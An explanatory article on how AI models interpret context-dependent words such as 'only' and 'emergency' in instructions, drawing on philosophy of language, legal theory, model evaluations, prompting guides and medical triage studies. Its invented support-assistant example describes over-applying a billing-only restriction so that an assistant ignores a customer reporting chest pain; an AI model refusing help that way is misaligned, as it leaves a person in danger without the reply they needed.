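# How AI systems interpret context-dependent words in instructions, and whether stating the scope prevents errors

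## What an instruction leaves for the reader to fill in

A context-dependent term is a word whose application depends on the situation in which it is used as well as on its dictionary meaning. Examples include "only", "every", "urgent" and "emergency". Someone who knows what "emergency" means may still not know whether an employer who uses it in a note means to include a broken printer. This matters for AI because people now direct many AI systems with written instructions in ordinary language, and few instructions avoid such words. These systems include language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text, and agents, which are language models that can also act through tools, for instance by editing files or running commands.

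The scope of an instruction is the set of cases, objects, times and actions its author means it to cover. Authors rarely write all of it down and leave the reader to fill in the rest, which mostly works between people who know each other. It is less clear what an AI model uses to fill in the rest, what kinds of error follow when it uses the wrong thing, and whether an author can prevent those errors by stating the scope explicitly.

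### An invented example

Suppose that a web-hosting company, invented for this purpose, runs a support assistant built on a language model. Before any customer writes, the assistant receives standing instructions from the company, which developers call a system prompt. This one has two sentences:

> Only answer questions about billing. In an emergency, page the on-call engineer.

A new human employee would probably nod at this and start work. Then three customers write in.

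The first customer has found two charges for March on her card and wants one refunded. This is clearly a billing matter, but strictly speaking she has made a request rather than asked a question, and the assistant may have a tool that issues refunds. The prompt covers answering her, but it is unclear whether it also covers issuing the refund.

The second customer writes that his online shop went down at nine and that he is losing orders. This doesn't look like a billing question, so the first sentence of the instruction seems to rule out a reply. The second sentence may apply, if one shop being offline counts as an emergency for a company with thousands of customers. If it does, and the assistant pages the engineer, it is unclear whether the assistant may tell the customer, because that would be an answer about something other than billing. The shop may also be offline because his card expired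 and the company suspended the account. The outage would then have been a billing matter from the start, but the assistant can discover this only by looking at the account.

The third customer, halfway through a conversation about an invoice, writes that she has chest pain and is alone. This is an emergency by any dictionary definition, so a literal reading of the prompt requires the assistant to page someone who repairs servers and not answer her about the chest pain. Nobody at the company wanted that, and almost any human employee would tell her to call an ambulance without feeling that they had disobeyed anyone.

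The prompt leaves out four things, which the reader has to infer from the situation. One is the domain of "only", the set of things the word ranges over. If the domain is the support topics a customer might raise, "only" rules out server configuration but still lets the assistant greet people, ask for an account number or recommend calling an ambulance. If the domain is everything the assistant might write, "only" rules out all of these.

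The reader also has to fill in the threshold for "emergency", meaning how serious a situation must be for the word to apply. Many situations fall between a slow-loading page and a fire in the data centre, and the prompt doesn't specify which of them count.

A system prompt normally applies to the whole conversation, but the reader may still have to work out how long each part applies and whether to act on it more than once. Once the assistant has paged the engineer, does the limit to billing end, so that it can pass on news about the repair? If the shop comes back and fails again twenty minutes later, should the assistant send a second page?

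The reader must last infer which actions are permitted. The prompt names two, answering and paging. The assistant may also have tools for reading a customer's payment history or restarting a server, and the prompt neither permits nor forbids their use. Mistakes here can affect more than the conversation, since the assistant might restart a server or issue a refund.

### Domains, standards and open texture

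*Language in Context* (Stanley, 2007) reprints a paper by Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó on quantifier domain restriction, the way context limits the set of things, or domain, that a word such as "every" or "some" covers. In their example, a person who says "Every bottle is empty" is very unlikely to mean every bottle in the universe; she means the bottles in the room, perhaps, or the ones she has just bought. The sounds, grammar and dictionary meanings are the same on every occasion but the message varies, so they cannot determine the message by themselves. Stanley and Szabó point out that communication can fail even when the hearer catches every sound and has an ideal grasp of the language. A model that is fluent in English may therefore still pick the wrong domain for "only".

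Stanley and Szabó divide the problem in two. When a driver points at one of his tyres and says "That is flat", a descriptive account identifies what "that" refers to on this occasion. A foundational account explains why it refers to that tyre and no other, citing, for example, his pointing or his intention. Philosophers disagree about which of these determines the reference, even in so simple a case. Stanley and Szabó mostly set the foundational problem aside, but anyone who follows instructions has to deal with it. If the domain of "only" in the hosting company's prompt is "support topics", something must make it so, and a reader cannot use an intention that the drafter did not convey.

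Gradable adjectives, words such as "tall" and "expensive" that apply to a greater or lesser degree, have a threshold much like that of "emergency". In an example from the introduction to Stanley's book, "Jack is tall" may convey that Jack is tall for a fourth-grade student, although neither "Jack" nor "tall" refers to school. Kennedy (2004), in *Towards a Grammar of Vagueness*, calls the missing information the "standard of comparison". Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a test for this. "XJ6 is a small asteroid" implies only that XJ6 is small for an asteroid, not that it is small.

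Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, distinguish relative standards, which depend on context, from absolute ones. The MIT notes list "wet" and "dry", "bent" and "straight", and "open" and "closed" as words whose standard is a minimal or maximal amount of the property. This work concerns adjectives, but the noun "emergency" depends on "urgent" and "serious", whose standards clearly vary with context. An hour offline is more serious for a florist's shop on 13 February than in August. An author can sometimes replace a relative word with something closer to an absolute one. "If the server does not respond at all" requires no comparison with other outages, but it doesn't cover a server that responds so slowly that nobody can pay.

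A third idea comes from law, and it explains why careful drafting does not remove the problem. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word needs a core of settled cases if people are to communicate at all, and that this core is surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable ones. Facts do not come already classified, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding the cases in the penumbra.

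Three years later, Hart returned to the park example in *The Concept of Law*. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he traces the difficulty to two handicaps of anyone who makes rules in advance. The first is ignorance of fact, because nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The second, which follows from the first, is that the rule-maker's aim is indeterminate for cases he has not considered. A council that bans cars for the sake of quiet has not yet decided whether to keep out a child's electric toy car for the same reason. When the case arises, somebody has to choose, because there is no earlier decision to discover, and the choice makes the aim more definite. Rules of interpretation can reduce such doubts but cannot end them, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

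The chapter calls this condition open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, warns against using it as a synonym for vagueness. "After dark" in a rule about headlights is vague, because the drafter can foresee arguments about dusk. Open texture is the possibility that even a precise term becomes uncertain when something unforeseen happens. J. L. Austin's example was a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

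Schauer also distinguishes cases where the meaning of the words is uncertain from cases where the words are clear but following them gives a silly or unjust result. Among the hosting company's customers, the shop that went down at nine is the first kind, because reasonable people could disagree about whether one outage is an emergency. Chest pain is the second kind, because it is clearly an emergency but following the instruction still gives the wrong result. An exact scale of severity for outages would settle the shopkeeper's case but wouldn't change the result for the woman with chest pain.

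### What a model has to go on

A human colleague at the support desk would fill these gaps from experience. He remembers that the engineer was furious when someone woke her over a forgotten password, and he knows that the billing rule appeared the week after a trainee gave a customer bad advice. If he is still unsure, he asks someone nearby.

The assistant has less to go on. Its system prompt carries the company's authority but is two sentences long. The customer's message may be the only evidence of what has happened, but customers may exaggerate, for example by writing "EMERGENCY" about an invoice. A customer also can't widen the company's instruction merely by insisting that his server trouble counts as billing. Tool results may help a good deal, since an account record can show that the company suspended the shop for non-payment, and a status page can show whether one site is down or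 three thousand.

A model also relies on its training, which gives it a general sense of how people use words and what companies usually want. When an instruction doesn't supply a meaning for a word, the model uses the one it learned in training, called the word's prior meaning. For "emergency", that meaning draws on hospitals and fires as well as data centres. Training can make a sensible guess likely, but it cannot include what this company decided last spring unless somebody published it.

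Some companies give the model internal documents or notes from earlier conversations, which help only where someone has written down what the instruction leaves out. The model can also ask for clarification, but it is usually talking to the customer, who did not write the instruction and cannot say what its author meant.

### Misapplication, literal reading and purposive reading

Misapplying an instruction means either applying it to cases its author did not mean (over-application) or failing to apply it to cases the author did mean (under-application). Which one does harm depends on the instruction. Over-applying a restriction makes an assistant refuse too much, as when it ignores a mention of chest pain because the topic is not billing. Over-applying a permission makes it do too much, as when it pages an engineer over a late invoice.

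The legal philosopher Lon Fuller invented a case that shows both errors in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart. A statute sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, and police bring two men before the judge. One was waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, sitting upright and snoring gently. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but police arrested him before he fell asleep. A literal reading applies the words as written, even where the result defeats their evident aim, so it convicts the passenger and frees the man with the pillow. A purposive reading applies the words in light of what their author was evidently trying to achieve, so it frees the passenger and convicts the other man. Fuller asks whether a judge who chose the purposive reading would have been unfaithful to the law at all.

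Definitions can produce the same double error. In the teaching notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020), someone uses past cases to define a "vehicle" as something that people normally use on land, has four wheels and can carry a person. Under that definition, a ban on vehicles in the park would exclude wheelchairs and allow helicopters.

Reading a rule according to its purpose can make it stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case of 1951. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor, and a statute required pneumatic tyres on any "vehicle". The magistrates acquitted him. The appeal court disagreed, partly because the rule existed to protect road surfaces, and for that purpose a coop on iron wheels was a vehicle. *Law and Language* notes that the answer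 might have been different if the statute had taxed vehicles. All the judges knew what "vehicle" means in English but disagreed about what it covered in this statute. The same question would arise outside court if Burr's mother had told him not to take farm vehicles down her driveway without tyres.

There is also a respectable case for following an instruction's literal wording. Schauer describes bad results as something we sometimes accept in order to stop judges, bureaucrats or police officers from rewriting a rule to serve what they think, perhaps mistakenly, is best. A hosting company might likewise prefer an assistant that turns away a few fair questions to one that decides for itself which limits the company took seriously. This argument is good for questions about server configuration, but it is weak for the customer with chest pain, because a single off-topic sentence could save that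 customer's life.

### The forms of explicit scoping

Explicit scoping means stating the scope in the instruction itself, through a definition, a boundary, an exception, an example or a reason. One sentence may combine two of these. The hosting company could add any of the following.

| Form | Wording the company might add | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "An emergency is a fault on our side that makes a customer's site unreachable." | The threshold, and the kind of emergency |
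| Boundary | "Page once per incident. Do not issue refunds or restart servers." | Duration and permitted actions |
| Exception | "If anyone may be in physical danger, tell them to contact the emergency services." | The domain of "only", for one sort of case |
| Example | "Changing a payment card is billing. Changing a domain name is not." | The domain of "only", near its edge |
| Reason | "We limit you to billing because customers have acted on wrong technical advice." | Cases that nobody listed |

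Hart's chapter compares two of these forms through a father who wants his son to behave properly in church. He can tell the boy that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering, or he can take off his own and tell him to watch. The demonstration leaves the boy to work out which features matter, such as which hand to use or whether to put the hat under the seat. The general rule states the relevant feature and seems far more certain. In a doubtful case, however, the rule works much as an example does, according to *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, and the reader has to ask whether the new case is sufficiently like the plain one.

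According to the same chapter, exceptions work well when they are few and simple to describe, as with self-defence in a rule against killing. Where circumstances vary too much for that, legislatures set a loose standard, such as a "fair rate", and leave an administrative body to fill in the details for each industry. The hosting company could likewise tell its assistant to pass doubtful cases to a human supervisor. This would establish who decides the scope without stating the scope itself, but a supervisor would have to be awake when the shop goes down.

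## What "only" excludes

The instruction "Only answer questions about billing" doesn't specify what "only" excludes, and to work that out, a reader first has to decide which part of the sentence "only" goes with. If it goes with "billing", questions about other topics are out. If it goes with "answer", the assistant may explain a charge but not refund it. In speech, people usually stress the part they mean, which linguists call the focus.

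### Focus and alternatives

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) illustrates focus with a standard example, in which Mary gives one book to her teacher, one to her friend, and nothing to anyone else. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK", with the stress on the last word, is true. Moving the stress to "teacher" makes the same sentence false, because the friend got a book too.

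The usual explanation is alternative semantics, which the linguist Mats Rooth developed in a 1985 dissertation and a 1992 paper. On this account, the hearer replaces the focused phrase with others of the same type, which gives a set of alternatives to the original sentence. Stressing "book" gives alternatives such as "Mary gave her teacher a pen", while stressing "teacher" gives alternatives such as "Mary gave her friend a book". "Only" then denies every alternative that the original sentence does not already imply.

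The rule can be put more exactly. Let p be the sentence without "only", and let C be the set of alternatives that matter on the occasion. Relative to C, "only p" means that every true member of C follows from p:

> For every q in C, if q is true, then p entails q.

The speaker normally also takes p itself for granted. The part about entailment is needed for sentences like "Mary only gave her teacher TWO books". Giving two books entails giving at least one, so "only" does not exclude the alternative that Mary gave at least one. It does exclude the alternative that she gave three, because giving two does not entail giving three.

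The focus determines what type of thing goes into C, but not which things. Mary may also have given her teacher a cold, and nobody would accuse the speaker of lying about the book. Hearers leave colds out of C because they assume the conversation is about presents. Stanley and Szabó described this domain restriction for "every", and a reader of "only" has to work it out after finding the focus.

### One instruction, four readings

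An instruction isn't true or false, so its alternatives are things the reader might do, and "only" forbids them. Suppose an office tells its assistant, "Only email the manager on Fridays". The focus determines what the assistant must avoid.

| Focus | Meaning | An act it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| FRIDAYS | Email the manager on Fridays and on no other day | Emailing the manager on Tuesday |
| MANAGER | On Fridays, email the manager and nobody else | Emailing a supplier on Friday |
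| EMAIL | On Fridays, contact the manager by email and in no other way | Phoning the manager on Friday |
| EMAIL THE MANAGER | On Fridays, email the manager and do nothing else | Updating the accounts on Friday |

Each of the first three readings permits the acts that the other two forbid, so an assistant that chooses the wrong one can make both kinds of mistake. If the office meant FRIDAYS and the assistant chooses MANAGER, it may email the manager on Tuesday, which under-applies the rule, and not reply to a supplier on Friday, which over-applies it. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the assistant must email the manager every Friday or is just allowed to email then.

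Most human readers would use what they know about offices to choose FRIDAYS, without noticing the other readings. They can easily imagine a manager who dislikes interruptions, but not an office that writes to nobody else on Fridays. The written sentence doesn't show which word is stressed. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (Sheffield, Misra and colleagues, 2025) points out, in discussing the related word "just", that a text-only model has no access to the intonation that often settles the meaning in speech.

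Other sentences in the same prompt can help show what "only" excludes. In the hosting company's prompt, "only" could apply to the whole phrase "answer questions about billing", which would forbid the assistant from doing anything else. But in the next sentence, the company tells the assistant to page an engineer in an emergency. The broad reading would make the two instructions contradict each other, so a reader has good reason to choose a narrower one.

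Authors can also move "only". "Email the manager only on Fridays" naturally has just the first reading in the table, and "On Fridays, email only the manager" has just the second. This takes no extra effort, but it settles only the focus. The assistant still can't tell from the second wording whether an automatic receipt to a customer counts as an email to somebody else.

### "Only if" and "whenever"

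A shop might tell its returns assistant "Refund only if unopened". The focus is now the condition, and "only" excludes other conditions under which the assistant might give a refund, such as the item being opened but faulty. The instruction does not require the assistant to refund every unopened item. If R is "the assistant refunds the item" and U is "the item is unopened", "R only if U" means that R implies U, while "R whenever U" means that U implies R. The two differ on two of the four possible outcomes, refunding an opened item and refusing to refund an unopened one.

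| Outcome | "Refund only if unopened" | "Refund whenever unopened" |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened, refunded | Complies | Complies |
| Unopened, not refunded | Complies | Violates |
| Opened, refunded | Violates | Complies |
| Opened, not refunded | Complies | Complies |

Suppose a customer returns an unopened kettle after three years, without a receipt. Under "only if" the assistant may refuse a refund, but under "whenever" it has to give her one. If the kettle has been opened and is faulty, the assistant must refuse a refund under "only if", while the "whenever" rule doesn't apply.

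Rooth's rule gives this result if the reader takes p to be a permission, "you may refund an item if it is unopened". "Only" removes the permission under other conditions, so the assistant may refund unopened items but doesn't have to. If the reader takes p to be a command, "refund an item if it is unopened", the assistant must refund every unopened item, and the whole instruction means "refund an item if and only if it is unopened".

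People often hear "only if" as "if and only if". A customer who sees the sign "Refunds only if unopened" expects to get her money back for an unopened kettle, since a shop with further conditions would normally have mentioned them. Her expectation is reasonable, but the shop could add "and only within thirty days" without contradicting the sign, whereas the same addition would contradict "We refund whenever the item is unopened". A shop that wants to state both what it will refund and what it won't can write, "Refund every unopened item returned within thirty days. Refund nothing else."

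"Only" is also ambiguous when it shares a sentence with a word such as "required". "You are required to refund only unopened items" may mean that the assistant must refund unopened items and nothing else. It may also mean that unopened items are the only ones the assistant has to refund, and that it can use its discretion with the others. Linguists call this a scope ambiguity. Here "scope" means the part of a sentence that a word operates on, which is narrower than the scope of an instruction. Kamath and colleagues' 2024 study of scope ambiguities in language models predates the release of the models that Pasternak tested.

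### Tests of "only" in language models

Pasternak tested "only" and other expressions whose effect depends on focus, such as "too" and "usually". The dataset has 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in where the focus falls, and 52 of them contain "only". In one of these, the model is told that Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. It should then prefer "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" to "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar", which would mean the bar serves no food.

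Pasternak used eight written substitutes for spoken stress, including capitals, bold type and italics, which made 2,256 pairs in all. The seventeen models came from three families with openly available weights, Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. They ranged from 600 million to 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size.

The study compared two ways of finding out what a model has learned. The first used the probabilities that a language model assigns to any text that might come next. A model that has learned how focus works should give the right sentence a higher probability than the wrong one. The second asked the model directly, either to pick the better of the two sentences (forced choice) or to judge one sentence at a time (yes/no). Guessing would get half of the pairs right under any of these methods.

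Every model did better than chance on the probability measure. Small models did much worse when asked, which fits earlier findings that answering questions about language is an extra task. Some of the larger models did better when asked. The best results all came from forced choice: Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3 per cent with one wording of the question and 91.7 per cent with another, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 91.3 per cent. These scores combine all the expressions. Pasternak charts the results for "only" without giving numbers and describes them as mostly high for the best model in each family, with lower results for "too".

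Some of this success may come from the sentences themselves, since English speakers stress some words more often than others. When Pasternak removed the background information, the larger models still did slightly better than chance, so a few answers were guessable without it. But they did far better with the background, which means they were using it.

A second experiment replaced capitals and italics with random strings of symbols around the focused phrase, which were unlikely to have marked stress in any model's training data. Accuracy fell, but every model stayed above chance on the probability measure. Accuracy generally fell less on forced choice than on the probability measure. Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom produce emphasis unless asked, so they give an emphasised sentence a low probability whether or not the emphasis is in the right place. Forced choice avoids this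 problem because the model reads the two sentences side by side.

The questions are probably the better guide for an assistant that has to follow a system prompt, because it reads the prompt rather than writing it. But forced choice is easier than the task in practice, where the assistant sees one sentence with no alternative to compare it with. The yes/no test is closer to that, and the models did worse on it, staying near chance when random symbols marked the focus, although Pasternak acknowledges that better questions might have raised the scores. A larger difference from practice is that every test sentence marked its focus, while "Only email the manager on Fridays" normally appears in plain type. High scores therefore show that these models can use a mark of focus when they get one, but not which phrase they choose without one.

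### Related words

"Just" can mean "only", but it has other uses. "Just restart the server" may mean that the assistant should restart it and change nothing else, or it may mean that restarting is simple and the assistant should go ahead, in which case "just" doesn't exclude anything.

Sheffield and colleagues tested whether ten open models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, could tell such uses apart. An expert wrote 90 sentences, fifteen for each of six senses, and the team labelled another 149 from film and television subtitles. The models received a definition and examples of every sense and had to name the sense used in each sentence. On the expert's sentences, all but the smallest model did well above chance. Accuracy was 24 percentage points lower on average on the subtitles, where always answering "exclusive", the sense closest to "only", would have been right about 40 per cent of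 the time. Adding the two preceding lines of dialogue lowered accuracy by another five points on average. It helped only the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, which gained ten points but still did no better than always answering "exclusive" would have done.

In a second test, the models saw two sentences and judged whether "just" had the same use in both. The same method worked well for the unrelated senses of "bat" and "bank". For "just", most models separated the adjective, as in "a just ruler", from the other uses, but none fully captured the finer distinctions. The models were small or mid-sized and from an earlier generation, so their scores don't transfer to the frontier models of 2026. The drop from written examples to subtitles is still a useful warning, because instructions typed in a hurry are more like film dialogue than a linguist's examples.

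Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, studied four phrases that put two items in focus and rank them: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that a tiny rock is easier to lift. The researchers measured whether each phrase made a model more likely to continue with the implied ranking than "or" did, because a model might otherwise succeed just by knowing about rocks.

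The researchers tested 36 models. With one exception, those below roughly 400 million parameters did no better than chance, even though very small models handled the grammar of the phrases well. Above that size, accuracy generally rose with the number of parameters, and a few models of about 400 million parameters exceeded 90 per cent. Saved copies of Pythia-12b from different stages of training showed that it learned the grammar early and the meaning much later. Fluent use of a focus phrase is therefore weak evidence that a model draws the right inference from it, at least for very small models.

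None of these studies tested the largest commercial models or asked a model to carry out an instruction. Still, their results make it unlikely that a capable model in 2026 doesn't understand the basic meaning of "only". When such a model misapplies the word, a more likely cause is that the person who wrote the instruction left out the focus or the domain, or used "only" more loosely than the model interpreted it.

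### "Only report high-severity issues"

Loose use of "only" occurs in software development, when companies ask AI models to look for bugs in new code. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that Opus 4.8 may follow instructions such as "only report high-severity issues" and "be conservative" more faithfully than earlier models did. The model may examine the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, then leave out those it judges to be below the stated bar. Precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, typically rises. Measured recall, the share of existing bugs that are reported, can fall even though the model has become better at finding them.

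Anthropic gives no figures for this effect, or for the internal tests in which it says Opus 4.8 had higher recall and precision than earlier models.

By Anthropic's description, the model interprets "only" correctly. An instruction to report only high-severity issues excludes medium- and low-severity ones. Some prompt writers presumably just wanted fewer trivial issues reported, and earlier models may have interpreted the instruction that way. The fall in recall also depends on which bugs the developer counts. If a test gives credit for minor bugs that the prompt excludes, a model that follows the prompt will score lower.

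At CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, Flores and Vijay (2026) compared Opus 4.8 with the company's existing mix of models on 100 proposed code changes from open-source projects. With Opus 4.8, the system caught what a senior reviewer would flag on 72 per cent of the changes, up from 68 per cent. However, critical findings fell from 35 to 29 and major ones from 119 to 81. They tentatively attribute the drop to Opus 4.8 following review instructions literally, so that conservative wording suppresses more findings than it used to.

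The numbers don't fit that explanation very well. A model that held back everything below a high bar should report fewer trivial problems, but minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled. The comparison also used different models, so it can't isolate the effect of one sentence in the prompt. Running Opus 4.8 on the same 100 changes with and without "only report high-severity issues" would test that effect directly. Flores and Vijay recommend dropping conservative language and filtering the results afterwards, but they don't publish such a comparison.

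Anthropic's main recommendation is similarly to have the model report every finding, with its estimated severity and confidence, and filter them in a later step. For developers who want a single step, the guide suggests replacing words like "important" with a specific standard: the model should report any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and "only omit nits like pure style or naming preferences".

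That last wording also moves "only" from reporting to omitting, which changes how the model handles doubtful cases. A model told to "only report high-severity issues" tends to leave out a bug of uncertain severity, because a bug has to qualify to be mentioned. It tends to report the same bug when told to "only omit nits", because a finding then has to qualify to be left out. An author who can't define the boundary precisely can still choose which mistake does less harm. In a review of payment software, a few pointless comments probably do less harm than a missed bug.

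### Formal English for a user who writes in French

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, includes an example in which "only" applies to a two-word phrase, "formal English". An operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) has written "Respond only in formal English and do not use casual language", and a user then writes in French.

If the focus is "formal", the operator has ruled out other styles, such as slang, and a formal reply in French would be acceptable. If the focus is "English", the operator has ruled out other languages, including formal French. The second half of the instruction slightly favours the first reading because it draws a contrast with casual language, not with other languages. But an operator who cared only about tone had no need to write "English", unless they hadn't considered users who speak other languages.

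According to the constitution, Claude should consider which behaviour the operator would most plausibly want, and whether the operator failed to anticipate users who don't write in English. If the rest of the system prompt doesn't help, Claude might reply formally in both languages. This is a sensible hedge because the user gets an answer she can read and the operator gets English text. But if the operator meant to strictly ban other languages, the French half of the reply violates the instruction. Replying in both languages also doubles the length, which matters more in a chat window on a phone than in an email.

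The passage describes what Anthropic intends. It does not measure how often Claude models answer such a user in French, in English or in both, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution's preface that the models' behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

The operator could have prevented the problem by naming the excluded alternative. The same document includes an invented airline's instruction, "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to", whose last four words show that its writer anticipated customers asking. "Reply in formal English, even to users who write in another language" would do the same here. Explaining the reason can also work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends explaining why an instruction matters, because Claude can generalise from the explanation. If the operator adds that its staff check every conversation and read only English,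 that settles how Claude should reply to users who write in French, Portuguese or any other language.

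## What counts as an emergency

The hosting company's prompt doesn't tell its assistant how serious a problem must be to count as an "emergency", and the right threshold depends on who is using the word. A leaking pipe is an emergency to a plumber who advertises an emergency service, but not to a hospital's emergency department.

Even when everyone agrees on what "emergency" means, the assistant may not know whether a particular case qualifies. Chest pain can come from a heart attack or a pulled muscle, and a customer who reports that his site is down may only have lost his own internet connection. The assistant therefore has to decide how sure it must be before it acts, which depends on how bad a false alarm or a missed emergency would be.

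### How sure the assistant has to be

Suppose the assistant can either raise the alarm or stay quiet. If it raises a false alarm, someone bears a loss, L_false. If it misses an emergency, someone bears a loss, L_miss. Both losses are measured relative to the outcome of the right decision, so a correct decision has zero loss, even when an engineer loses sleep to deal with a real outage.

Let p be the probability that the case is an emergency. Raising the alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. Staying quiet is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L_miss. The assistant should raise the alarm when the first is smaller:

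> (1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss

Adding p × L_false to both sides gives L_false < p × (L_false + L_miss), and dividing by the sum of the losses gives the rule:

> Treat the case as an emergency when p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the assistant should act when an emergency is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should act when the probability of an emergency is above 10 per cent. Someone has to judge how many needless ambulances would be as bad as one missed heart attack, but the rule doesn't require them to put a value on a life.

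### One word, two thresholds

In the first example, the outage, suppose that waking the engineer for a false alarm costs the company $300 in overtime and goodwill, and leaving a real outage until morning costs it $900 (both numbers are invented). The threshold probability of a real outage is then 300 / (300 + 900), or 25 per cent.

If missing a heart attack is 499 times as bad as a needless ambulance trip and an evening in hospital, chest pain counts as an emergency when the chance of a heart attack is above 1 / (1 + 499), or 0.2 per cent.

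Suppose the assistant receives 100 messages of each kind, and each message has a 5 per cent chance of being a real emergency.

| | Raise the alarm every time | Never raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 messages about chest pain | 95 false alarms, a loss of 95 units | 5 missed heart attacks, a loss of 2,495 units |
| 100 reports of an outage | 95 false alarms, a loss of $28,500 | 5 missed outages, a loss of $4,500 |

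The probability is the same in both rows, but the assistant should send the people with chest pain to hospital and not wake the engineer. No single threshold gives both results. A threshold below 5 per cent would wake the engineer 95 times for nothing, and one above it would miss five heart attacks. Different invented numbers would move the two thresholds, but as long as the thresholds differ, some cases will fall between them.

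The thresholds also depend on circumstances. On 13 February, a missed outage might cost the florist's shop $2,700 instead of $900, which lowers the threshold from 25 to 10 per cent. The speaker's identity mostly affects p, because a system administrator who reports a dead database gives the assistant better evidence than a customer who tends to exaggerate.

The rule assumes that there is a fact about what counts as an emergency and that the assistant is unsure of it. But sometimes the assistant knows all the facts, such as that one shop has been offline for an hour, and the company never said whether one shop is enough. In that case, p can stand for the probability that the company would want its engineer woken. The arithmetic is the same, but only the company can resolve this doubt, so checking a status page won't help.

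A false alarm also harms people other than the person who gets the advice. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, a study of software for hospital staff, notes that sending people to emergency care when they don't need it takes scarce resources from others and can worsen crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes. A threshold for calling something an emergency will therefore be somewhat too low if it is set with only the individual patient in mind.

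The assistant usually has a third option, which is to find out more. This is worth doing when the answer could move p across the threshold and the delay would do little harm. Checking a status page before waking the engineer takes a second or two. Asking five questions about a pain may take several minutes, and a person having a heart attack should spend that time calling an ambulance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* applies similar reasoning to an agent's tools. A shopping agent should consult the user over much smaller doubts before a payment than before a search, and a coding agent should be quicker to ask before deleting a file than before searching through one. A mistaken payment or deletion may be hard to undo, while a mistaken search wastes only a moment.

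### Tests of medical triage

Most measurements of how language models handle urgency come from medicine. Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is recommending more urgent care than the patient needs.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran soon afterwards. They wrote 60 short cases from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was. The team gave the chatbot 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race or whether somebody played down the symptoms, and collected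 960 answers.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies and over-triaged 65 per cent of non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians. It did well on the cases in between and on textbook emergencies such as strokes. Over-triage includes telling someone to see a doctor within a few weeks when she could have stayed at home, so the figure doesn't mean that the chatbot sent 65 per cent of non-urgent cases to hospital.

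The figure for emergencies comes from only four vignettes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports from the released data that the figure represents 33 errors in 64 answers. Two of the vignettes describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each condition appears once with measurements such as laboratory results and once with symptoms only. The two asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 errors.

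The prompt was also unlike a patient's message. It required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompt and a rewrite in a patient's own words, which the models answered either in prose or with a single letter. Two language models then assigned each prose answer to one of the four levels.

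The table gives the number of answers, out of 12, that recommended the emergency department immediately. A range means that the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient's words, prose | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7–8 | 12 |
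| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

When the judges marked a prose answer as under-triage, they always placed it one level below D, at "within 24 to 48 hours". The answers themselves were more urgent. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't test. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions.

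Under the threshold rule, these models chose the third option and tried to learn more before settling on an answer. That is sensible if the patient has a meter nearby and reads the whole message. It's riskier if she stops reading at "today" and waits until the evening. A test with one message and one reply can't detect whether she does. In 60 per cent of the study's prose answers, the advice to escalate depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

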